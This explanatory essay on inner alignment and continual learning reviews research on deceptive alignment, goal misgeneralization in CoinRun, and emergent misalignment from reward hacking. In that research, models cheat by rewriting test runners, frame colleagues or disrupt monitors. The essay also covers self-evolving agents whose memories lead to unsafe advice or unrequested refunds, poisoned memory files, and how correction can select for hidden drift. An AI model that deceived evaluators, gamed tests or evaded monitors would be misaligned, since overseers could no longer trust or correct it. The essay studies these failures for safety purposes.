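A capable mesa-optimizer might also recognise that it is in training and behave as the base objective requires, so that training leaves its own objective unchanged. Hubinger and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. Demski and Garrabrant explain why longer testing does not solve the problem in general. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and printing a single 0 would be a disaster. Some programs print 1 for an extremely long time before they print 0. The longest such delay among programs of a given length grows with that length faster than any function a computer can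 calculate, so a tester has no general way to calculate how long to watch. This result covers arbitrary programs, and trained networks may be easier to predict.

### Doing the work or seeming to have done it

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar difficulty in nesting by composition. They call it subsystem alignment, which means keeping an agent's parts from working against each other. An agent that builds houses should not create a subagent that cares only about stairs, because that subagent might fill the house with them. The agent also should not give the subagent the whole goal of building a good house, because the subagent would then face the same problem as the agent. The subagent needs a narrower goal that still depends on the whole one, such as building stairs that suit the house.

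Even a well-chosen subgoal can go wrong if the subagent's reward depends on another part's judgment. Demski and Garrabrant ask how a system can get a part to do X, rather than just convince the rest of the system that it is doing X, without giving that part the entire goal.

Suppose the searching subagent earns one point for every claim that the research assistant's coordinator accepts as checked. Checking a claim properly takes ten minutes, but writing a convincing note about a check that never happened takes one. An honest subagent earns 6 points an hour, while a dishonest one can write 60 notes and earn more unless the coordinator rejects at least nine-tenths of them. If training then improves the subagent's writing faster than the coordinator's judgement, the coordinator rejects a smaller share of the notes, and a system that used to work stops working. In Demski and Garrabrant's terms,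 the system lacked robustness to relative scale, which means that its safety depended on its parts having similar abilities.

The failure in this artificial example also occurs in real systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers more accurate. The objective was at fault because the evaluators' approval was an imperfect stand-in for correctness. Even a part with perfect inner alignment would have learned to persuade the evaluators.

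One partial remedy is to take feedback from a source the part doesn't control. For example, the coordinator could open the cited page itself instead of reading the subagent's note about it. This takes time and works only for claims the coordinator can check. Demski and Garrabrant think the problem may be manageable when humans design every part, or when an agent deliberately sets every subgoal. They worry more about parts produced by a search, because nobody wrote down the subgoals for those parts.

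### Chains of optimizers

A mesa-optimizer might create another optimizer, whose objective could differ from its own. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with a maze whose exit is always at position (10, 10) during training. The base objective is to reach the exit, but the network learns to reach (10, 10). While it runs, it builds another search procedure to find a route, and that procedure tries to get as far as possible from the starting point at (0, 0).

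If the training maze ends at (10, 10), all three objectives lead to the same place. Other mazes separate them:

| Maze | Reach the exit | Reach (10, 10) | Get far from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends at (10, 10), exit at (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Ends at (10, 10), exit at (3, 7) | (3, 7) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Ends at (20, 20), exit at (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (20, 20) |
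| Ends at (20, 20), exit at (20, 20) | (20, 20) | (10, 10) | (20, 20) |

A developer who only moved the exit would notice a failure but could not tell which objective had caused it. The post compares the chain to a game of telephone, in which each link carries less of the original message. That is a reasonable expectation, but in the last row two errors cancel, and the procedure furthest from the base objective is the one that finds the exit.

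According to the post, a network is very unlikely to create a new optimizer within a single pass through its weights, and the risk is more likely to come from lasting resources that people give a model, such as the ability to write and run programs. Current agents already write programs and give instructions to subagents, so they have the means to create other optimizers.

According to the post, only a moderately competent optimizer would create a misaligned one. A weak optimizer couldn't create another, and a strong one would either align its creation or realize that making it was a bad idea. The lower limit is doubtful because a process that tries enough candidates can create an optimizer without being competent in any ordinary sense. Gradient descent has no understanding of the networks it produces, and natural selection had none of brains. The upper limit is doubtful because it assumes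 that skill at aligning optimizers eventually overtakes the difficulty of the task. A stronger optimizer can also build stronger successors, which may be harder to align, so the dangerous middle range might have no upper end. The post supports its claim by analogy with people who invent technologies before they know how to control them, and offers no experiment.

The post advised avoiding mesa-optimizers altogether instead of trying to align them. Commenters objected that this amounts to not building advanced AI, since systems that plan are likely to be more capable. One proposed making alignment "hereditary", so that a model has a method for aligning whatever it creates and passes that method on. The author replied that a model with the right objective might still make a mistake in its search and create a misaligned optimizer. In 2023 the author withdrew the advice in an added note, calling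 the post confused and saying that avoiding mesa-optimizers sounded like "never building powerful AI".

### The agent that ran past the coin

The best-known experiment on learned goals uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

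In goal misgeneralization, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It differs from reward hacking because the agent now scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents sought it far more reliably, and randomising a larger share helped more. Very little of a training score can depend on the difference between two goals. An agent that ignores coins still touches many by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, found that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, and suggests that the standard agent may simply have been better at staying alive. If an agent that ignores coins collects 55.5% of the moved ones and all the others, it still gets 99.1% of the available reward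 when 2% of levels are randomised. A developer could easily overlook the missing 0.9%, but it was enough to change what the agents learned.

In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. But a little variety is not always enough. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region.

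In other tests, agents learned different substitutes for the intended goal. Agents trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Agents rewarded for opening chests were trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, they collected every key before opening the last chests, and sometimes tried to collect the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed the keys they were already carrying.

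The CoinRun agent also had two learned parts that conflicted. The actor chose the moves. The critic estimated future reward, and training used its estimates to improve the actor. The critic gave high values to being next to the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. A reward for reaching coins had therefore produced a critic that valued the wall and an actor that moved right.

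These results show that behaviour can be competent and wrong in a consistent direction, but not that the agent represents a goal or searches for ways to reach it. A habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same runs. Langosco and colleagues say their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization, but they propose a test to separate a wrong goal from incompetence. It compares how probable a path is if the agent is heading for some goal with how probable it is under an arbitrary rule. In a small grid world, the test gave a path to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a path that got stuck about 7%. However, the test also uses only behaviour, and the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

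### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, each with its own objective. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied the lasting effects of earlier stages. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. In a second stage, they trained most of the agents to find another object. They then put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first.

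Training had never required the agents to rank objects, yet their choices were mostly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the difference between two scores sets the probability of choosing one over the other. If three objects scored 2, 1 and 0, an agent would choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 73% of the time each, and the first over the third 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the data correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

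The scores also depended on the agents' training history. After the second stage, agents still favoured the shape or colour of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the second goal's other feature less. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a red diamond would tend to care more about red and less about diamonds than one whose first goal shared neither feature with the second. When the goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could also change the final preferences considerably.

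This is stronger evidence of something like a goal than the CoinRun runs, because the agent's choices in situations it has never met can be predicted from a few numbers. But it is still only evidence about behaviour, and an agent drawn to crosses by reflex could earn the same scores. The lesson for developers is that a model's latest training objective may not describe what it is steering towards, even when its task is simple and its history is known.

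### When learned cheating spreads

In late 2025 Anthropic reported a more worrying kind of generalization, in which language models that learned to cheat on its coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces many other kinds. Reward hacking is a fault in the objective, but here the fault seemed to change how the models behaved where the objective did not apply.

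Attempts to reproduce the result with open models have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models on programming problems that the models could pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before any test ran. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but the wider misbehaviour varied. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could expand its role by framing a colleague. One version of a 7-billion-parameter model did so in 65% of trials, and a version that differed only in its random starting conditions did so in 39%. In another test, about disrupting a system that would monitor the model, the same versions misbehaved in 4% and 10% of trials respectively. A single goal, such as gaining influence, would not obviously produce that pattern.

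Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a clearer effect in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but its scores on the misalignment tests stayed close to those of models that never had. The reward and the cheating were much the same with and without these instructions, so the wider effect seems to depend on what the cheating meant to the model. Giving such instructions is called inoculation prompting, and it had no measurable benefit in the experiments of Golechha and colleagues.

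Jose and Stastny also tried to give the model the same idea in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended that view in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had neither the documents nor the permission. The model's statements about cheating therefore predicted poorly how later training would change it.

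The strongest contrary result comes from Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS, a 120-billion-parameter OpenAI model, on a wider variety of tasks and left the models to discover the tricks themselves. Both models learned to cheat frequently. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and once learned to replace the test-running program with one that always reported success. But the scores stayed near zero on six tests of wider misbehaviour, except for one test that Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before training. A different kind of training could make both models broadly misaligned, so the low scores don't mean they were immune.

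Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. A model with a strong drive for reward should look for weaknesses wherever it could gain a higher score. But in unfamiliar environments these models often tried one idea and gave up, even when a little more exploring would have raised their score. Yudelson and Ivanov add that nearly all their tasks involved software and that the training may have been too weak to produce a general drive.

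A model can also pass standard tests and still give misaligned answers when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model never gave a misaligned answer when asked what to do about boredom on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip. In a second experiment, 20% of the training data was insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time when a prompt asked it to format its answer like code. Further training on 10,000 harmless examples did not fully remove the problem in models trained on insecure code, and inoculation prompting left similar triggers.

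So these models can fail in ways that a test misses, as the argument about inner alignment predicts. But the failures depend on cues from the training data, and Dubiński and colleagues interpret them as conditional personas, which differ from a mesa-optimizer that pursues one hidden objective everywhere.

### Does reward become a goal?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action, and that those processes need not involve a concept of reward. The CoinRun agent fits this description well because its reward came from coins, but training strengthened moving right, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it sought either coins or reward.

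Turner's argument weakens the common fear that a sufficiently trained agent will automatically try to seize control of its own reward. The problem of inner alignment remains, because if reward doesn't become the goal, something else may. The argument also doesn't rule out agents that come to seek reward. A language model can know what a test is and reason about how to pass it, and if that reasoning leads to reward, training will strengthen it. The models that wrote "let's cheat" were reasoning this way, at least on familiar tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov's results suggest that such reasoning can become common without turning into a general aim.

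### Is evolution a fair comparison?

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate their argument with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Ackley and Littman had simulated a version of this in 1991. Each simulated creature had two small neural networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was, using weights that were inherited from its parents and fixed for life. The other chose actions, and learned during the creature's life to choose those that raised the first network's rating. Creatures that survived long enough reproduced, and passed on their inherited weights but nothing they had learned.

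Populations that both evolved and learned tended to last longer than populations that did only one or the other. Selection, rather than the designers, produced evaluators that rated food as good, because creatures with such evaluators learned to eat. In one long-lived population, inherited behaviour later became good enough that creatures no longer depended on learning, and selection stopped keeping their evaluators accurate. This experiment provides more evidence about an internal objective than the others do, since researchers could read the evaluator directly. But the designers had built in a place for an evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show that training would create one without that provision.

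In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objected to comparing evolution with the training of a network. Evolution is a slow outer loop that shapes genes, while a brain learns in a much faster inner loop. A brain changes an enormous number of times within one generation, but almost none of those changes reach the genes. Gradient descent directly updates the weights that store what a network has learned, and each step builds on the last. On this view, the human counterpart of training a network is learning within a lifetime, so the gap between people's values and their genes' success is weak evidence about how far a trained network's goals would differ from its training objective.

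Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They call evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but they point out that evolution has to specify a brain through the limited information in DNA, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. They also note that early humans could not have learned from their senses that genes existed, while a network's training data may contain a lot of information about its objective. These differences make evolution a poor basis for estimating how large a gap to expect in a trained network. They don't affect the argument from the red doors, which requires only that two goals lead to the same behaviour in training, or the CoinRun result, where gradient descent adjusted the weights directly and the agents still learned to run past the coin.

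How well Pope's objection applies also depends on which two loops one compares. It is strongest for the weights of a single network during training. The slot-machine agent loses what it learned within a task when the task ends. That makes it more like genes and brains, though its two loops differ far less in speed. If an agent can keep notes from one task to the next, some of what the inner loop learns survives without passing through the outer loop.

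## What happens when an agent keeps changing in use?

An agent that carries notes from one task to the next keeps learning after its developers have finished training it, which is a form of continual learning. Users have good reason to want this, because an assistant without it will repeat a mistake however often they correct it. But the agent people use in June may then differ from the one its developers tested in January.

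### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

The research assistant that came to prefer short answers to accurate ones could hold this preference in its context, in a lasting memory or set of tools, or in its weights.

| Place | How long the changed goal lasts | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Until the job ends | Anyone who can see the text of the job | Start a new job |
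| Memory and tools | Until someone edits or deletes the file | Anyone with access to the files | Delete the entry, and any later entries that grew out of it |
| Weights | Until further training changes them | Nobody directly; researchers can test behaviour or study the network's internals | Restore an earlier copy and lose what the agent has learned since, or train it again |

A file may do harm even when people can read it. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) describes agents that rely on text files for their skills, memories and even values. It reports that in March 2026 researchers at Cisco showed that malicious instructions in the memory file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could silently change the agent's behaviour across sessions and projects, because it treats the file as authoritative.

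Weights are harder to repair. As Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out, developers can delete a harmful document, but they have no reliable way to cut a harmful pattern out of a network. The same weights hold both the model's skills and its safety training, so learning a new skill can erase some caution. The article therefore reserves the term "continual learning" for changes to weights. That is too narrow for judging risk, because a model with fixed weights can also become much less cautious as its memory grows. (HOPE fits the table badly, since some of its weights change as it reads.)

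### Agents that improve and become less safe

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how self-improvement affects an agent's safety. They call the harmful cases misevolution. The harm is a side effect of ordinary self-improvement, without anyone attacking the agent or deliberately training it on bad examples.

In their description, an agent has four parts that can change: its model, its memory, its tools and its workflow, which is the order in which it takes steps and combines results. If θ_i stands for all four parts before task *i*, τ_i for the record of what the agent did, and r_i for the feedback, the agent updates itself by

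θ_(i+1) = f(θ_i, τ_i, r_i)

The feedback can come from the environment or from the agent's own criticism of its work. The designer looks for the update rule f that maximizes the sum of u(τ_i, r_i) over all tasks, where u usually measures performance. Caution affects this sum only if u includes it. If u is the number of bugs a coding agent fixes, two update rules that lead to the same number of fixes score equally, even if one leaves the agent willing to write malware.

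The agents did get better at their tasks. One coding agent went from solving 46% of 50 software problems to solving 60%, and an optimised workflow raised accuracy on short programming exercises from 81.6% to 93.3%.

### Changes to the model

Absolute Zero trains a single model in two roles. As proposer, the model invents coding problems and gets a higher reward for problems it can learn from. As solver, it tries to answer them, and a Python program checks the results. Shao and colleagues compared four Qwen models, with 7 or 14 billion parameters, before and after this training.

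All four models gave fewer safe answers on all three general safety tests. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. The fall was much larger on 160 requests for malicious code. One 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 50 of them before the training and 1 afterwards, while its score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. When the researchers repeated the training themselves and tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

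The training problems contained nothing openly harmful. To look for another cause, Shao and colleagues trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions from this process. Its share of safe answers on HarmBench was 70.5% at the start, 63.5% after reinforcement learning and 52.25% after imitation. The researchers suggest that optimisation pressure may be the main cause. The comparison shows that harmless data can erode caution and that the training method matters, but it doesn't isolate optimisation pressure, because imitation and reinforcement learning differ in many other ways.

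SEAgent operates a computer by mouse and keyboard and practises on tasks that grow harder as it improves. After this practice, the share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The original agent refused to put a frightening image into a video to startle viewers, but the trained agent opened an image editor and began the task. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on tasks involving phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks with the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

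### Changes to the memory

The largest fall in refusals came without any training. SE-Agent (a different system, despite the name) solves software problems and draws lessons from its attempts. Shao and colleagues ran it on 50 problems for three rounds with Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code, first without its memory and then with it. Refusals fell from 159 (99.4%) to 87 (54.4%), and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. In the other 40 cases with memory, the agent neither refused nor produced an answer that counted as a success.

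The memory may not explain the whole fall in refusals, because the prompt's instructions changed too. Without the memory, the prompt was a single sentence describing the model as a helpful coding assistant. With it, the prompt also included an instruction to learn from earlier successful tasks and use their strategies. Testing that instruction followed by unrelated text would show how much of the fall came from the wording. Such details can matter. Before any self-improvement, another model in the study refused 46.3% of these requests in one experiment and 36.3% in another, though this 10-point difference is far smaller than the 45-point fall.

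Other tests used AgentNet, a system that stores past successes and failures and retrieves them for new tasks. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case came with a made-up memory of six past interactions, in which the wrong action had usually pleased people.

In one medical case, reassurance had a 99% success rate in the memory and sending people to the emergency room had 1%, because earlier patients had complained about false alarms. When a user wrote that he had been shot in the chest, Gemini 2.5 Pro advised rest, water and deep breathing. In a service case, a customer only asked about the exchange policy, and the same model refunded the latest order. Refunds had a 99.5% success rate in the memory, compared with 2% for explaining the policy.

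The seven models behaved unsafely in about 72% of cases on average when they had memory, and in none when they didn't. In one of three runs, GPT-5 behaved unsafely in 14 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39. GPT-5 and Claude did not behave unsafely in any of the finance cases. Shao and colleagues suggest that high stakes trigger a model's safety training, and Claude's explanations fit this. In a similar gunshot case, it noted the poor ratings for emergency visits and recommended one anyway.

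The researchers also let a memory build up over 100 rounds with simulated customers. The service agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Here the agent did produce its own memory, but the feedback was artificial. According to the published instructions, one simulated customer was to give a high score only if a sales representative lied about a product.

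### Changes to tools and workflows

In the tool experiments, an agent first did a harmless task for which it could write a reusable tool, such as unpacking an archive. It was then given a similar task with a hidden danger, such as an archive built to overwrite a password file. Across eight models and 25 pairs of tasks, the second task went wrong 65.5% of the time on average. Sometimes the tool was faulty, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records, then later used it on medical records, where ages and postcodes could still identify patients. The experiments did not include a comparison with agents that write new code each time, so they show that reuse is risky but not how much risk it adds.

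Agents were even worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in eight popular software projects to create 371 samples, then asked six models to package each sample as a tool. The best model refused 7.28% of the samples.

In the workflow experiment, an optimiser rearranged the steps of a coding system for 20 rounds to raise its score on programming exercises. The best workflow generated three answers and had the model pick one. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. In the example the paper analyses, the selection step favoured the most complete answer, which was also the most harmful.

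This could happen without any part becoming less cautious. If each of three attempts refuses 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, and the selector takes any answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do. That happens 0.363³, or 4.8%, of the time. This is close to the observed 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, because repeated attempts by one model are seldom independent.

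### Lost caution or a changed goal?

Misevolution can mean that an agent loses caution or that its goal changes. An agent that has lost caution does harmful things when asked, but may still be trying to do what the user wants. If its goal has changed, it steers towards a different outcome even when nobody asks for it. The malware tests measure caution and provide no evidence that the coding agents had started to favour malware. The agent that startled viewers was following an instruction.

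The refund looks more like a changed goal, because the customer hadn't asked for one. Shao and colleagues call this goal drift, from serving people to earning high ratings. But the prompt had defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90 from the start. Emptying the memory left that target in place and removed the agent's evidence about what earns high scores. A model with no record of past ratings would sensibly send a gunshot victim to hospital whether its goal was to save his life or to get a high rating from him, so the control cannot distinguish the two goals.

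A better test, similar to moving the rat's water, would be to keep the agent's memory but tell it that ratings no longer count. If it then sent the victim to hospital, it had been pursuing the target in its prompt. If it still recommended deep breathing, the memory had left it with a habit. Removing the target from the prompt would show whether a memory alone can create such a goal.

It would also help to know which memory entry did the damage. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a suitable method, which freezes an agent's memory partway through a series of tasks, then runs later tasks with the full memory and with one entry removed, repeating each comparison five times. In the database tasks, the memory is frozen after task 30 and the comparison covers tasks 31 to 40. This isolates the effect of a single entry, but if two entries contain the same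 lesson, removing one could show little effect because the other remains.

### How well the remedies work

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies. They trained the evolved model on about 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers, told the agents with memories to treat those memories as "references" rather than rules, and instructed the workflow's selection step to avoid harmful answers.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After self-improvement | After the remedy |
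|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (Absolute Zero, 7B base) | Safe answers on HarmBench | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (AgentNet cases) | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Every remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety. The reminder recovered 12.5 of the 45 points SE-Agent had lost, without reducing its score on software problems. Extra safety training recovered a larger share of a smaller loss, but it needs human supervision and outside data, which partly defeats the purpose of a system that improves itself. The workflow remedy came only after people had found the faulty step.

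Telling models to check a project's safety before packaging it had the largest effect. The refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for one model and from 2.70% to 68.5% for another, so both still accepted nearly a third of them. The refusal rate for clean projects is also needed to judge these agents, because an agent that refused everything would score 100%.

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) found that reward hacking through memory and unsafe reuse of tools persisted at levels they call non-negligible, and that reminders in the prompt gave only superficial protection. More encouragingly, agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, may not have become less safe. The report comes from the same laboratory as the 2025 study and shares some of its authors, so it doesn't independently confirm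 that study's findings.

Later in 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to make the safeguards evolve too, in *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety*. Their system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check an agent's actions for particular dangers, keeps them in a library, and combines old checks with new ones when a similar danger appears. It did better than four other defences on three sets of tests with four models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe actions it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, stayed between 0.86 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect.

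But a safeguard that writes its own tools can also misevolve. On average, more than 20% of the checking programs EVOLVE first wrote contained security weaknesses. A separate auditing step reduced the share from 44.78% to 8.20% in one group and from 15.89% to 1.87% in another. A language model judged whether each program was weak, so these figures depend on which weaknesses it can recognise. EVOLVE judges whether a particular course of action is unsafe, so it may miss a slow change in what the agent is trying to achieve.

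### How an agent's values might change

These experiments mostly concern caution. A 2026 LessWrong post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, argues that continual learning could also change an agent's values, and describes three ways this could happen.

One problem is that developers lose control over how learning generalises. They can choose training tasks carefully before release, but afterwards the agent learns from whatever job it has. The post compares this to people whose work changes them, such as employees who bill by the hour and become less honest about their time. Jobs that last for weeks might also favour agents that plan for distant outcomes.

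The Oxford Martin article describes a hypothetical case in which 100 users object when a coding assistant refuses a request, and 95 of them have legitimate reasons. An assistant that learns from user satisfaction will learn to give in. The five dishonest users are satisfied too, so their feedback contains no sign of the harm.

Good evidence shows that training can have unwanted side effects. The self-trained Qwen models became less cautious even though their data was harmless, and Liu and colleagues report that contaminating only 1–5% of the training data was enough to cause dishonesty in other areas. But it is less certain that such side effects lead to new values. The models that Yudelson and Ivanov taught to cheat misbehaved mostly on tasks where cheating helped. Developers can also screen what a deployed agent learns from, or mix in regular training on the character they want it to have.

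The second route is value systematization, AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, the research assistant might value both accuracy and brevity, notice that they conflict, and settle on "never waste the reader's attention". This principle explains most of what it did before, but it could also lead the assistant not to mention an error in last week's answer, because a correction would take time to read.

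This is dangerous only if the agent thinks about its goals as well as how to reach them, extends that thinking to its basic values, reaches a lasting conclusion, and acts on it. The post makes a reasonable case for the first condition, since a planner that asks whether a subgoal is worth pursuing is already questioning goals. It also lists events that might lead the agent to question its basic values, such as conflicts between them, unfamiliar situations, a new understanding of what a concept like consciousness refers to, or developers asking for such reflection. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, for example, invites the model to examine its values.

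Lasting memory makes the third condition easy to meet. The fourth condition is the weakest, because a model may write down a principle without following it. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, what a model said about cheating poorly predicted how later training changed it. The post relies on analogies with human philosophers and offers no experiment in which an agent's values became simpler through reflection. Some systematization would be good, since people have sometimes extended their moral concern this way.

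The third route is the spread of values between copies of a model, which may share a memory file or, in future, the same weight updates. The post draws on an argument by Alex Mallen, an AI safety researcher, that agents seeking long-term influence are especially likely to spread their values, because they have a reason to pass them on. Suppose 1,000 copies share a memory, and 10 of them seek such influence. If each of the 10 writes 20 notes for its successors and each of the others writes one, then 1% of the copies write about 17% of the notes.

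The argument also needs evidence that the notes influence the copies that read them. The post cites chatbot personas that persuaded users to recreate them in other conversations, which shows that a persona can spread with human help. The Moltbook result suggests that contact between agents isn't always enough, although it concerned safety in general rather than particular values. A developer can also limit the effect by restricting who may write to shared memory.

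### The case for bounded and legible updates

According to the post, all three routes are more dangerous if updates are unbounded and illegible. Updates are bounded if the agent cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested, and legible if people can see what the agent has learned. Text in a memory file is usually more bounded and more legible than a change to the weights. A monitor can search the text for worrying conclusions, detect when several copies of the agent start to write the same thing, and delete that text.

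SE-Agent shows the limits of this advice. Its memory held plain-text lessons about fixing software, and someone reading them would probably not have expected the agent to write malware. Yet its refusals fell by almost half, with no change to its weights. Readable notes may therefore have effects that nobody can predict by reading them, and keeping the weights fixed only loosely limits how an agent behaves. The stronger argument for storing lessons as text is that developers can remove them and check whether the old behaviour returns.

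Text also has a drawback, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in files could copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. The post still argues for text, mainly because shared memories that people cannot read seem more dangerous.

Whether developers will accept the limits depends partly on how much the limits reduce what agents can do. According to the post, companies will probably hesitate to publicly release agents whose updates are unbounded and opaque, but they may use them internally, and open-source versions will probably appear. The post quotes Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, who argues that an AI could not invent whole new fields by learning only through its context. If he is right, developers working on the hardest research will have a strong reason to change the weights.

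Continual learning could also help with safety. If an agent's memory is readable, monitors can examine it along with the agent's reasoning and actions. Developers could correct a bad response soon after it happens, although the post leaves open whether methods that teach skills quickly would teach good values equally well. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better. A commenter added that an agent's choice of what to remember might reveal its preferences. This might hold as long as the agent has no incentive to tailor its notes to the people checking them.

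### Does correction select for hidden drift?

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has argued that correcting an agent as it drifts can select for undetected drift. If developers remove every harmful change they notice, only the ones they miss remain.

Suppose a group of agents contains 100 harmful changes, 80 easy to see and 20 hard to see. In each round of checks, developers find and remove 90% of the visible changes and 10% of the hidden ones. After one round, 8 visible and 18 hidden changes remain. The hidden share has risen from 20% to 69%, but the number of hidden changes has fallen slightly, so the agents are safer. But developers may see only the 8 visible changes and conclude that the agents are almost free of harmful changes.

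The result is worse if drift continues. Suppose a new harmful change replaces each one that developers remove, and 20% of the new changes are hidden. The number of hidden changes rises to about 33 after the first round and eventually settles at about 69. Correction has more than tripled the number of hidden changes, although the total is still 100.

This conclusion assumes that new drift keeps appearing, that some of it is consistently harder to detect, that the undetected changes last, and that developers correct the symptoms they see without removing the cause. In the experiment from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, feedback made AI systems more convincing but no more accurate. This shows that selection of this kind can happen in training, but not how strong the effect would be in an agent that learns while in use.

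The argument would fail in many cases if developers responded to any serious problem by restoring a version of the agent they trust, because this removes the hidden changes along with the visible one. However, they also lose the useful things the agent has learned since then, and the approach works only if the old version was sound. The argument also fails if both kinds of drift have the same cause and developers fix that cause. Surprise checks with new methods would help too, because one method may easily detect a change that another misses. Developers could also keep the results of some checks out of the agent's training, so that the agent doesn't learn what those checks detect.

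### Why tests before release become less informative

Safety testers usually examine a model with fixed weights and assume that users will receive the same model. The talk abstract *What happens after we solve continual learning?* points out that many evaluation and alignment methods depend on a single static model. If an agent keeps learning in use, test results describe it only as it was when tested.

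A tester who watched the service agent for 50 rounds would have seen stable behaviour, but a single refund led it to change at round 60. Testers cannot try every history in advance. If each of 50 sessions could go in one of two ways that matter, there would be about a quadrillion possible histories. An agent in real use will also build up chains of events over months, with each note influencing the next, and the LessWrong post argues that invented memories would be a poor substitute. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) adds the difficulty that a robot that chooses its own practice tasks partly determines what it will learn from.

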